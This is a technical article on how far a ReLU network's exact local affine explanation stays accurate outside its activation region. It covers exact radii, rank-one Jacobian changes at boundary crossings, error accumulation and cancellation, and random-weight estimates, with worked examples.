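# How far a ReLU network's local affine explanation holds beyond its exact activation region

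## What a local affine explanation is and where it is exact

In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the hidden units, or neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant called its bias. If the total, called the pre-activation, is positive, the neuron outputs it unchanged; otherwise it outputs zero. Around almost any input, the network computes a single affine function, which is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this function exactly and read it as an explanation of the output. The explanation is exact only in a region around the input, and in trained networks that region is usually very small.

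### The activation pattern and the local affine map

Take an input $x$ with $d$ features and a network with $L$ hidden layers. Layer $l$ computes

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad a^{(l)} = \max(0, z^{(l)}), \qquad a^{(0)} = x,$$

and the output is $f(x) = W^{(L+1)}a^{(L)} + b^{(L+1)}$. A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is negative. The list of on and off states across all hidden neurons is the activation pattern of $x$.

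Now write the states of layer $l$ as ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix $D^{(l)}$. At $x$, applying the ReLU rule amounts to multiplying by this matrix: $a^{(l)} = D^{(l)}z^{(l)}$. The mask wipes out the rows of the off neurons and leaves the others alone. With the pattern fixed, nothing nonlinear remains, and the layers multiply out. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, give the closed form for any depth. With two hidden layers it is

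$$f(x) = \underbrace{W^{(3)}D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}W^{(1)}}_{J(x)}\,x + \underbrace{W^{(3)}D^{(2)}W^{(2)}D^{(1)}b^{(1)} + W^{(3)}D^{(2)}b^{(2)} + b^{(3)}}_{c(x)}.$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input feature, and $c(x)$ is an offset. They define the local affine map of $x$, $A_x(x') = J(x)x' + c(x)$, for any input $x'$.

Each row of $J(x)$ holds one coefficient per input feature, and people read these like regression coefficients. One network in Sudjianto and colleagues' work scores credit data with 35 features and outputs a log-odds. Inside the region, a coefficient of 0.3 would mean that one more unit of that feature adds 0.3 to the log-odds, regardless of the other features' values. For a classifier with several classes, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) call the entries of row $i$ the decision features of class $i$ in *Exact and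 Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. With images, one can display the row as a picture.

Exactness sets this explanation apart from surrogate methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on perturbed copies of an input. Chu and colleagues compared the two on 600 test images from each of two Fashion-MNIST tasks (small greyscale pictures of clothing). On coats versus pullovers, LIME's fitted models gave predictions very different from the network's. The local affine map is exact at each image, so it reproduced the network's prediction every time. But it was not always easy to read. Its coefficients for coats versus pullovers made a cluttered picture, and Chu and colleagues had to constrain the network's weights in training to get a cleaner one.

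### Why the exact region is a convex polytope

The local affine map at $x$ holds on the set of inputs with the same activation pattern as $x$, called the exact region of $x$. A first-layer pre-activation is affine in the input, so the inputs that keep that neuron in the same state form a half-space. As long as every first-layer neuron keeps its state, the second-layer pre-activations are also affine in the input, and each adds another half-space constraint. The same holds for every later layer. The exact region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, one per hidden neuron, which is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded. Chu and colleagues prove the general version for any piecewise linear activation.

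Because activation regions are convex, if two inputs share an activation pattern, every input on the straight segment between them shares it too. Comparing the patterns at the two endpoints is therefore enough to confirm that the whole segment lies in one region.

A segment leaves the region at a boundary crossing, where one neuron switches on or off. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that in a network with one hidden layer, the number of crossings between two inputs equals the number of entries in which their activation patterns differ. In deeper networks there can be more crossings than differing entries, because a neuron may switch off and back on along the segment.

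### The exact radius

How far can an input move in any direction before the pattern changes? Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, answer with a formula for the exact radius in Euclidean distance:

$$r_{\text{exact}}(x) = \min_{j}\; \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2},$$

where $j$ runs over all hidden neurons and $\nabla z_j(x)$ is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input. Each ratio is the ordinary distance from a point to a hyperplane. A neuron close to zero has a near boundary, and so does a neuron whose pre-activation changes steeply with the input. For other norms the denominator changes to the dual norm: if distance is the largest change in any single feature, the gradient's entries enter as a sum of absolute values.

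Many of the half-spaces are redundant, meaning that the others already define the region without them. Chu and colleagues remove these constraints with a separate procedure before showing the boundaries to a reader, but the radius formula doesn't require this step. If constraint $j$ is redundant, the largest ball around $x$ that satisfies all the other constraints lies inside the region, so it satisfies constraint $j$ too. Hyperplane $j$ is therefore at least as far from $x$ as the nearest of the others, and including it cannot lower the minimum.

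The minimum is still correct when the network has deep neurons, even though the gradient at $x$ describes a deep neuron only while the earlier neurons keep their states. Farther out, the neuron's true boundary bends away from the flat hyperplane in the formula. But no neuron switches until a ball growing around $x$ touches the first hyperplane, so the gradients are still correct up to that point.

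The formula measures the distance to a change of activation pattern, which need not change the function. If every path from the switching neuron to the output passes through a neuron that is off, the switch does not affect the output. Lee and colleagues therefore treat their radius as a lower bound on the distance over which the derivative stays the same. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) shows that in a network with random Gaussian weights and one output, a switch can leave the function unchanged only if some entire later layer is off. For a layer of 40 neurons, the probability of that is $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. So in wide random networks nearly every switch puts a kink in the output, though the kink may be very small.

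### How small exact regions are

The nearest boundary is closer in a network with more neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, prove that at random initialization the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. Intuitively, with sensible initial weights, a neuron's pre-activation does not oscillate much along a line through input space, so it hits zero only a few times. Together, $n$ neurons therefore cross zero roughly $n$ times per unit of length, which leaves gaps of around $1/n$.

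The theorem gives only a lower bound and applies only before training, but the measured distances follow the same scaling. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and tracked the distance at 10,000 sample points. Throughout training, the average stayed between about $0.4/n$ and $1.5/n$, or about 0.002 to 0.0075 for a network of 200 neurons. Distances at individual points varied far more, ranging over many orders of magnitude in a single small network.

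Lee and colleagues found even smaller values. In an ordinary four-layer MNIST network, the median exact radius over the test images was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.11, about 180 times the median radius. The median radius was larger, at 0.0053, when distance was measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes instead. An image with this radius therefore keeps its activation pattern if any one pixel changes by one grey level (0.0039), but a change of two grey levels in the worst-placed pixel alters the pattern.

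Regions this small rarely hold two data points. The 10,000 test images in Lee and colleagues' network fell into 10,000 different regions. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, report that under 1% of inputs share a region even in simple MNIST networks. Tabular data can give a similar result. Sudjianto and colleagues' credit network needed 7,423 local maps for a training set of roughly 7,900 rows, and they regard regions with a single training row as a sign of overfitting. Data points share regions more often when the network has few enough neurons. In Chu and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST networks, which had only ten hidden neurons, about half of the sampled test images had exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour.

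More recent work examines where the boundaries lie rather than the average size of regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) develops a theoretical framework for the distribution of regions near the data. Özkan and Hirsch counted switches along straight segments between held-out records in a breast cancer dataset. Their formula predicted the counts accurately at initialization. After training, the counts fell along segments joining two records of the same class and rose along segments joining records of different classes. A single figure such as $1/n$ does not capture this variation. However, switch counts along a segment are not radii, and one small medical dataset provides little evidence about larger models.

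Radii for large models are scarce partly because they take so much computation. The formula needs the gradient of every hidden neuron, and Lee and colleagues' method obtains these with one forward pass per input feature plus one more. For a residual network on colour photographs with about 270,000 input values, they judged this too much computation and sampled gradients instead. Some papers also measure a different distance. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, measures how far a layer's internal representation lies from each neuron's boundary, which does not translate directly into a distance in input space.

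### What can stay the same outside the region

Outside the exact region, we know for certain only that the activation pattern is different. The output may still be close to the affine map's prediction, and the coefficients may still be close to the original ones. The predicted class may stay the same even if neither is close.

An affine explanation can be accurate even when the coefficients, the class or the output changes. A ReLU network is continuous, so close enough to a boundary, the old map still predicts the output on the other side to any desired precision, although the coefficients have already jumped by a rank-one change to the Jacobian. In Chu and colleagues' synthetic example, several regions straddle the decision boundary, so the class changes within a region while the same coefficients apply and the explanation stays exact. Lee and colleagues stress that a stable gradient can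 be large, in which case the output changes quickly and the affine map predicts the change correctly.

Sattelberg and colleagues showed that the predicted class can stay the same when the coefficients of the local map change. They clustered the local maps for each output of several MNIST networks and replaced every map with the centre of its cluster. With ten clusters per output, an Inception network's accuracy on test images fell from 99.1% to 96.6%, while a ResNet's fell from 98.9% to 81.7%, so how coarse the coefficients can be depends on the network. The procedure uses each image's own map to choose the centre, so it does not show that one image's map would work for distant images.

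### Value error, map drift and the approximate validity radius

To put numbers on the departure, compare the network at another input $x'$ with the explanation at $x$. The value error is

$$E_x(x') = \|f(x') - A_x(x')\|,$$

the gap between what the network outputs and what the local affine map of $x$ predicts. The map drift is

$$M_x(x') = \|J(x') - J(x)\|,$$

the distance between the two sets of coefficients. The gradient distortion that Lee and colleagues sampled in their photograph experiment is map drift for the true class's output, with absolute differences summed over pixels.

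A user who can live with a small value error sets a tolerance $\tau$, the largest error they will accept. The approximate validity radius is then the largest distance at which the explanation never breaks that limit:

$$r_\tau(x) = \max\{\, r : E_x(x') \le \tau \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le r \,\}.$$

The radius is infinite if the limit holds for every finite $r$. It is never smaller than the exact radius in the same norm, because the value error is zero throughout the exact region.

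A network with three hidden neurons shows how the two radii can part company. Let

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2) + v\max(0,\,3x_1+4x_2-7.5)$$

and take $x = (1,1)$. The third neuron is off there, with pre-activation $-0.5$ and a gradient of length 5, so its boundary is 0.1 away. The other two boundaries are at distance 1. The exact radius is 0.1, whatever the value of $v$, and the explanation is $2x_1 + x_2$.

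Suppose $v = 0.02$. Past the third neuron's boundary, the coefficients change from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.06, 1.08)$, a map drift of 0.1. For $r$ between 0.1 and 1, the worst value error within distance $r$ is $0.1(r - 0.1)$. With a tolerance of 0.05, the approximate validity radius is therefore 0.6, six times the exact radius. If $v = 2$ instead, the coefficients change to $(8, 9)$, the drift is 10, and the approximate validity radius is 0.105. Both networks have the same exact radius. They also predict the same class everywhere within distance 1 if the class depends only on the sign of $f$, which stays positive there.

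These quantities mean little until one specifies which output $f$ stands for. The natural choice is the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, because they are affine in the input inside the exact region and probabilities are not. One can still compare probabilities fairly by passing the affine map's logits through the same softmax function (which converts scores to probabilities), so that the error stays at zero wherever the map is exact. The same goes for the loss. But a tolerance on one scale does not carry over to another. In a two-class problem, overstating the log-odds by 2 moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.88 but changes a probability of 0.999 by less than a thousandth. A lender who reads coefficients as effects on log-odds should probably set the tolerance in log-odds. Someone who acts only on the probability may accept a looser limit where the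 network is already confident.

It is not yet known how fast the map drifts in real networks as an input crosses more boundaries. There is some reason to expect slow drift, since *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions were locally redundant, with similar affine functions. If that is typical, an exact radius of 0.0006 badly understates the distance over which an explanation stays approximately accurate. Even then, the approximate validity radius may not be the better guide to trust, because computing it requires knowing the worst value error over a whole ball of inputs, while the exact radius comes from a formula.

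## What changes when neurons switch, and how the changes add up

How quickly the local affine map loses accuracy outside its exact region depends on what happens at each boundary crossing. At a single crossing, the Jacobian changes by a matrix with a simple form, and the value error starts at zero and grows in exact proportion to the distance past the boundary. Over a longer path, these errors add up, and they can reinforce or cancel each other. Two networks with the same number of crossings can therefore differ nearly a hundredfold in value error.

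### One crossing

Pick a hidden layer $i$ and group the factors of the Jacobian around its mask:

$$J(x) = \mathbf{L}_i\,D^{(i)}\,\mathbf{R}_i, \qquad \mathbf{R}_i = W^{(i)}D^{(i-1)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}, \qquad \mathbf{L}_i = W^{(L+1)}D^{(L)}\cdots D^{(i+1)}W^{(i+1)}.$$

Row $j$ of $\mathbf{R}_i$ is the gradient of neuron $j$'s pre-activation with respect to the input, the same gradient that appears in the formula for the exact radius. Column $j$ of $\mathbf{L}_i$ lists how much each network output rises when the neuron's own output rises by one unit. Write $r_j$ for the gradient and $c_j$ for the column of effects. (The subscripted $c_j$ has nothing to do with the offset $c(x)$.)

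Now move the input across the boundary of neuron $j$. Entry $j$ of $D^{(i)}$ changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and every other mask entry stays as it was. Hence

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = \pm\, c_j\, r_j^{\top},$$

with a plus if the neuron switches on and a minus if it switches off. This is a rank-one matrix, which means that each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector $r_j$. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, derive it as a tool for recovering a network's weights from its outputs.

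A digit classifier with 784 input pixels and ten outputs has a Jacobian with ten rows, each of which can be displayed as an image. Switching neuron $j$ adds the same image, $r_j$, to every row, scaled by that row's entry in $c_j$. If the neuron is in the first layer, $r_j$ is its incoming weights, wherever the switch happens. If it is in the last hidden layer, $c_j$ is its outgoing weights, which are fixed, but $r_j$ depends on which earlier neurons are on. For layers in between, both $r_j$ and $c_j$ depend on which other neurons are on.

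The offset must also change, because a ReLU network's output is continuous. Near the crossing, the neuron's pre-activation is $z_j(x') = r_j\cdot x' + \beta_j$ for some constant $\beta_j$. The old and new maps must agree on the boundary, where this pre-activation is zero, so the offset changes by $\pm\beta_j c_j$ and the whole map changes by $\pm z_j(x')\,c_j$.

The sign of the resulting error does not depend on the direction of the switch. When a neuron switches on, the old map omits its output, which is now positive. When it switches off, the old map keeps counting a contribution that has gone negative, while the network has cut it to zero. In both cases the network's output differs from the old map's prediction by $+|z_j(x')|\,c_j$. Until the input meets another boundary, the value error is therefore

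$$E_x(x') = \|c_j\|\,\|r_j\| \times (\text{distance from } x' \text{ to the boundary hyperplane}).$$

The map drift, by contrast, jumps to $\|c_j\|\,\|r_j\|$ as soon as the input crosses the neuron's boundary, and stays there. In the previous section's three-neuron network, the third neuron had a gradient of length 5 and an effect of $v$, so its value error grew by 0.1 per unit of distance with $v = 0.02$ and by 10 with $v = 2$.

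### What the rank-one form does and does not limit

A rank-one change is confined to one direction in input space. If an input on the far side moves parallel to the boundary, the movement is perpendicular to $r_j$, so the old coefficients still correctly predict the change in every output. An input with 784 pixels can move this way in 783 dimensions.

The rank-one property does not limit the size of the change. The derivation places no bound on $\|c_j\|$ or $\|r_j\|$, and a single switch can change the coefficients by more than all earlier switches combined. For a network with one output, the rank-one property is trivial because the Jacobian is a single row, and the difference between two rows always has rank at most one. In that case, the informative part of the result is the formula for the row.

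When a network has several outputs, looking at only one of them can hide a crossing. If the entry of $c_j$ for that output is zero, its coefficients stay the same even though those of the other outputs change. As Abad and colleagues note, an exact zero has probability zero, but the entry may be too small to detect. Someone explaining a single logit can safely ignore such a crossing, but may not be able to when explaining why the network preferred one class to another, because that preference also depends on the other logits. If all the entries of $c_j$ are equal and nonzero, every row of the Jacobian changes, but the switch shifts every logit by the same amount and so leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

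Convolutional networks often contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window. These layers add boundaries at inputs where two values in a window tie for the largest. Because $\max(a,b) = b + \max(0, a-b)$, crossing such a tie is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU switch, so the same algebra applies. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) works out the corresponding change for pooling switches, which is again rank one.

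### Shared boundaries

The derivation assumed that neurons switch one at a time, which is the normal case for fully connected networks. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) studies networks in which neighbouring regions always differ in the state of exactly one neuron. Networks whose weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution have this property with probability one. The paper also proves that, in a network with $d$ inputs, a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. For 784 pixels, this means an average of at most 1,568 possible first crossings per region, each with its own rank-one change. In the paper's experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than the rest.

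A real network can nevertheless belong to the exceptional set by design. Armenta mentions pruned and weight-tied networks, which may contain exact copies of a neuron, and copies share a boundary. A later neuron can also share a boundary with an earlier one if it has zero bias, the earlier neuron is its only active input after the crossing, and the weight connecting them is positive. The later neuron's pre-activation is then exactly zero before the earlier neuron switches on and positive afterwards, so both switch on at the same boundary.

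Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, had to handle these cases because their algorithm lists all of a network's regions by stepping from each region to its neighbours. Flipping only the neuron that defines the shared face can give the wrong activation pattern for the neighbour. They prove that a neuron can change state at a face only if its own hyperplane coincides with the face or its pre-activation is zero throughout the region, so their algorithm checks only those neurons.

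Simultaneous switches do not spoil the rank-one form. Two affine maps that agree on a whole face can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it, so their Jacobians differ by a matrix of rank at most one, however many neurons switched. The individual contributions simply add up, and they may add up to nothing. One of Armenta's examples is the function

$$g(x) = \max(0, x-1) - \max(0, 1-x) + 1,$$

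which equals $x$ for every input. At $x = 1$ one neuron switches on, another switches off, and their effects cancel exactly. The activation pattern changes in two places while the function continues in a straight line.

### Switches without effect and boundaries that bend

A switch does not change the output when $c_j = 0$. Özkan and Hirsch showed that this is very rare in wide random networks. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) point out that when an entire layer is off over part of input space, several adjacent regions there can share one affine function.

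Depth also makes neuron boundaries bend. The gradient $r_j$ of a deep neuron depends on which earlier neurons are on, since $\mathbf{R}_i$ contains their masks. If neuron $m$ in the preceding layer switches on and feeds neuron $j$ with weight $w$, the gradient of neuron $j$ changes from $r_j$ to $r_j + w\,r_m$, and its boundary changes direction. Rolnick and Körding prove that a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. Their theorem holds for all but a measure-zero set of networks, provided that neighbouring regions never share an affine function. Their algorithm recovers the deeper layers of an unknown network by inferring weights such as $w$ from these bends.

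A bent boundary can close on itself. Gaines and Bi draw a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer boundaries are three straight lines that cut the plane into seven regions. The second-layer boundary is a ring of six segments around the central region. A straight path that enters this ring must leave it if it continues far enough, so the same neuron switches twice. Anyone tracing a path therefore has to recompute $r_j$ and $c_j$ after every switch.

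### The sum over crossings

Let the input travel in a straight line from $x$ to $x + u$, so that its position at time $t$ is $x + tu$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1. It crosses boundaries at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_N$. Write $r_k$ and $c_k$ for the gradient and the effect of the neuron that switches at crossing $k$, both evaluated at the crossing. Armenta shows that the Jacobian at the far end differs from the one at the start by the sum of the terms $\pm c_k r_k^{\top}$, and that the change in output equals the average Jacobian along the path times the step $u$. Subtracting the prediction of the local affine map from the true output gives

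$$f(x+u) - A_x(x+u) = \int_0^1 \big[J(x+tu) - J(x)\big]\,u\;dt.$$

Each crossing contributes to the integrand only after it has happened, which is for a fraction $1 - t_k$ of the path. A neuron that switches on has $r_k\cdot u > 0$ and enters with a plus. A neuron that switches off has $r_k \cdot u < 0$ and enters with a minus. Both products are positive, which leaves

$$f(x+u) - A_x(x+u) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-t_k)\,|r_k\cdot u|\;c_k.$$

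The value error is the norm of this sum. The formula is exact as long as the path meets the boundaries one at a time and crosses each one rather than running along it. Armenta assumes this condition for deep networks instead of proving that nearly all paths satisfy it.

The first two factors are never negative. They are larger for neurons that switch early, because the error has longer to grow, and for neurons whose pre-activations change quickly along the path. Whether the terms reinforce or offset each other therefore depends only on the effects $c_k$. The errors add up if the $c_k$ all push an output in the same direction, and cancel at least in part if their signs are mixed. With several outputs, the $c_k$ are vectors, so the errors may cancel for one class while accumulating for another.

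Suppose that $N$ crossings lie evenly along the path and that each has the same $|r_k \cdot u|$ and the same size of effect on a single output. Let $s$ be the error at the end of the path from a neuron that switches at the start. If all the effects are aligned, the total error is about $sN/2$. If their signs are like independent coin flips, the typical total is about $s\sqrt{N/3}$. For a hundred crossings, that is $50s$ against roughly $6s$, and the gap grows with $N$. The number of crossings alone therefore barely constrains the value error.

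In a network with one hidden layer, $c_k$ is just the neuron's outgoing weight and is the same wherever the neuron switches. If all the outgoing weights are positive, the function is convex and nothing ever cancels. Deeper networks have an additional source of cancellation, because an earlier neuron can undo what a later one has started. Take a single input $x$, two first-layer neurons $a = \max(0, x+1)$ and $b = \max(0, x-0.5)$, and one second-layer neuron whose output is also the output of the network:

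$$f(x) = \max(0,\; a - 2b - 1.2).$$

At $x = 0$ the second-layer neuron is off, and the local affine map predicts zero everywhere. As $x$ increases, this neuron switches on at 0.2 and the output starts to rise. The output reaches 0.3 at $x = 0.5$, where $b$ switches on and the output starts to fall. It returns to zero at 0.8, where the second-layer neuron switches off again. The three terms of the sum at $x = 1$ are $0.8$, $-1$ and $0.2$, which add up to zero. The three changes in slope, $+1$, $-2$ and $+1$, also add up to zero.

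The activation patterns at the two ends of this path differ only in neuron $b$, although there were three crossings. Armenta points out that without max-pooling, the number of differing neurons and the number of crossings are always both even or both odd. Comparing the endpoints takes only two forward passes, but here it would miss a value error of 0.3 halfway along the path.

### From map drift to value error

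Following a path crossing by crossing takes a lot of work in a large network, and the approximate validity radius involves every path out of $x$. A bound on the map drift offers a way round this. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, split the difference between two gradients layer by layer, using only the activation patterns at the two inputs:

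$$J(x') - J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{L}_i(x')\,\big[D^{(i)}(x') - D^{(i)}(x)\big]\,\mathbf{R}_i(x).$$

The easiest way to see why is to change the masks from those of $x$ to those of $x'$ one layer at a time, starting with the last hidden layer, and to record how much the product changes at each step. When it is layer $i$'s turn, the later layers already have the masks of $x'$ and the earlier ones still have the masks of $x$. With two hidden layers this gives

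$$W^{(3)}D^{(2)}(x')W^{(2)}\big[D^{(1)}(x')-D^{(1)}(x)\big]W^{(1)} \;+\; W^{(3)}\big[D^{(2)}(x')-D^{(2)}(x)\big]W^{(2)}D^{(1)}(x)W^{(1)},$$

where the middle products cancel and leave $J(x') - J(x)$. Bartlett and colleagues state the decomposition for networks with one output and no biases. Biases help decide which neurons are on but do not appear in the Jacobian, so the algebra is the same with biases and with several outputs.

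Each neuron whose state differs between the two inputs contributes one rank-one term, and neurons that switched and switched back contribute none. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the decomposition between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ has only one term, for $b$, and it is zero because the second-layer neuron is off at $x = 1$. The path sum gives the same result with three terms.

The decomposition reduces the drift to three factors per layer: how strongly the input drives that layer, which of its neurons have switched, and how strongly they drive the output. Multiplying the norms of these factors gives an upper bound on the drift but ignores any cancellation between neurons. Bartlett and colleagues bound all three norms in networks with random weights and conclude that such networks are nearly affine over a large ball.

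To get from drift to value error they use a second inequality:

$$E_x(x+u) \;\le\; \|u\| \cdot \max_{\|v\|\le\|u\|} \|J(x+v) - J(x)\|.$$

It follows from the integral above. Along the path, the Jacobian differs from $J(x)$ by at most the largest drift in the ball, so the integral is at most that drift times the length of the step. (With several outputs, the matrix norm must bound how much a matrix can stretch a vector, as the spectral norm does.) So if the largest drift within some distance, multiplied by that distance, is at most $\tau$, the approximate validity radius is at least that distance.

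The inequality can be loose because it assumes the largest drift applies along the whole path, whereas a drift that appears halfway along contributes over only half the distance. It also ignores the angle between $u$ and the gradients $r_k$. A crossing with a large gradient nearly perpendicular to the movement adds a lot to the drift but almost nothing to the value error.

There is no inequality of this kind in the other direction. A pair of neurons with very close boundaries can form a steep ramp,

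$$B\max(0,\,x-p) \;-\; B\max(0,\,x-p-\varepsilon/B),$$

which raises the output by only $\varepsilon$ but has slope $B$ while it does so. With $B = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the value error never exceeds 0.01, yet the coefficient is wrong by 100 over an interval of width 0.0001. Armenta uses a ramp of this sort to prove a related result about pairs of networks. At any nonzero $x$, two networks of the same architecture can have the same activation pattern and outputs that agree everywhere to within any chosen margin, and yet their local affine maps at $x$ can differ by as much as one likes. A large approximate validity radius therefore guarantees good predictions of the output, not stable coefficients. A user who cares about the coefficients themselves needs a limit on map drift too.

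### Three networks in which the two radii disagree

All of this occurs even in networks with a single input. In each example below, the leading $x$ is a direct link from input to output, which adds no boundary.

$$\text{(a)}\quad f(x) = x + \sum_{j=1}^{100} (-1)^{j+1}\,0.01\,\max\!\big(0,\; x - \tfrac{j}{100}\big)$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad f(x) = x + \sum_{j=1}^{100} 0.01\,\max\!\big(0,\; x - \tfrac{j}{100}\big)$$

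$$\text{(c)}\quad f(x) = x + 2\max(0,\; x - 0.5)$$

At $x = 0$ every neuron in all three networks is off, and the local affine map predicts that the output equals the input. This is exact for $x < 0$, so only movement to the right matters. Networks (a) and (b) have a boundary every 0.01 up to $x = 1$, and every boundary has an effect of the same size. The effects alternate in sign in (a), starting with positive, and are all positive in (b). Network (c) has one boundary, at $x = 0.5$, with an effect 200 times as large as each of those in (a) and (b).

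In network (a), the slope rises by 0.01 at the first boundary and drops back at the second. Over the 0.01 between them, the error grows by 0.0001. This happens fifty times by $x = 1$, where the value error is 0.005. For all larger $x$, the error stays at 0.005 because all hundred neurons are on and their effects on the slope sum to zero. With a tolerance of 0.05, the approximate validity radius is therefore unlimited.

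In network (b), the slope increases by 0.01 at each boundary, so the changes never cancel. By $x = 1$ the error is $0.01 \times (0.99 + 0.98 + \dots + 0.01) = 0.495$. It first exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 at $x \approx 0.321$, just after the 32nd crossing. If a fair coin flip had decided the sign of each slope change, the typical error at $x = 1$ would have been about 0.057, far closer to the error in (a) than in (b).

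Network (c) makes no error at all up to $x = 0.5$. Then the error grows at a rate of 2, so that it exhausts the tolerance at 0.525 and reaches 1 at $x = 1$. (The drift inequality allows an error of 2 there, twice the true value.)

| Network | Exact radius | Value error at $x=1$ | Approximate radius, $\tau = 0.001$ | Approximate radius, $\tau = 0.05$ | Approximate radius, $\tau = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
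| (a) | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.21 | unlimited | unlimited |
| (b) | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.05 | 0.321 | 0.637 |
| (c) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5005 | 0.525 | 0.6 |

The exact radius is far larger in (c) than in (a) or (b), and it is the same in (a) and (b) because their boundaries lie in exactly the same places. At a tolerance of 0.05, the approximate validity radius is largest in (a) and clearly smaller in (b). In (c), the exact radius is 95% of the approximate one. Someone who trusted the explanation in proportion to the exact radius would trust it fifty times as much in (c) as in (a), although in (a) it is never off by more than 0.005.

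The order also depends on the tolerance, so an approximate validity radius means little unless its tolerance is stated. At 0.001, network (c) comes first, as it does under the exact radius, because even the small errors of (a) exceed the tolerance. At 0.2, (c) comes last, behind (b), because its error starts late but grows fast and reaches 0.2 sooner than the gradually growing error of (b).

A single input hides one further difficulty, which is that cancellation can depend on the direction of movement. Give the positive effects to one feature and the negative effects to another:

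$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + \sum_{j=1}^{100} 0.01\Big[\max\!\big(0,\;x_1-\tfrac{j}{100}\big) - \max\!\big(0,\;x_2-\tfrac{j}{100}\big)\Big].$$

If both features rise together from zero, the path crosses boundaries two at a time and their effects cancel, so the local affine map is exact at any distance. If only $x_1$ rises, the errors accumulate as they do in network (b). With a tolerance of 0.05, the approximate validity radius is again about 0.321, and no number of tests along the diagonal would reveal this limit.

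## Theorems on networks with random weights

In a wide network with random weights, roughly half of the neurons push the output up and half down. The errors from boundary crossings therefore largely cancel, and the local affine map can stay accurate far outside its exact region. Theorems from 2021 confirm this for networks with one hidden layer and for deeper ones, but their guarantees are informative only for networks larger than any real one.

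### A rough calculation for one hidden layer

The estimate below is a back-of-envelope calculation, not a published theorem. Take a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, one output and no biases:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x).$$

The entries of each $w_j$ come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so each $w_j$ has a length close to 1. Each $a_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For an input of length $\sqrt d$, the output has a typical size of 0.7.

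Without biases, every neuron's boundary passes through the origin. In the plane containing two inputs separated by a small angle $\theta$, each boundary is a line through the origin with a random orientation, so it separates the inputs with probability $\theta/\pi$. About $n\theta/\pi$ of the $n$ neurons therefore change state between one input and the other.

The Jacobian at $x$ is the sum of $a_jw_j/\sqrt n$ over the neurons that are on, which is about half of them. The map drift is the length of a similar sum over the neurons that switch. Because the signs are random, the cross terms average out, and the squared length of either sum is roughly its number of terms divided by $n$. Hence

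$$\frac{M_x(x')}{\|J(x)\|} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{n\theta/\pi}{n/2}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{2\theta}{\pi}}.$$

The drift in the coefficients does not depend on the network's width. When $\theta = 0.01$, the input crosses about 32 boundaries with 10,000 neurons and about 3,200 with a million, but the coefficients drift by 8% in both cases.

The exact radius, by contrast, shrinks as the network widens. For an input of length $\sqrt d$ and a network with $n$ neurons, the nearest boundary is on average about $1.25/n$ away. With 784 features and 10,000 neurons, that distance is 0.000125. An angle of 0.01 corresponds to a step of length 0.28, which is more than 2,000 times the exact radius but leaves the coefficients within 8% of their original values.

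The value error follows from the sum over crossings. The number of crossings $N$ is proportional to the length of the step, and so is each neuron's contribution, because it contains the factor $|r_k\cdot u|$. With random signs, the total grows like $\sqrt N$ times the typical contribution, so it is proportional to the step length to the power 1.5. For a step perpendicular to $x$, whose length is a small fraction $\rho$ of the length of $x$, the typical value error is about $0.46\,\rho^{1.5}$. At $\rho = 0.01$ this is 0.00046, or 6 to 7% of the 0.007 change that the local affine map typically predicts.

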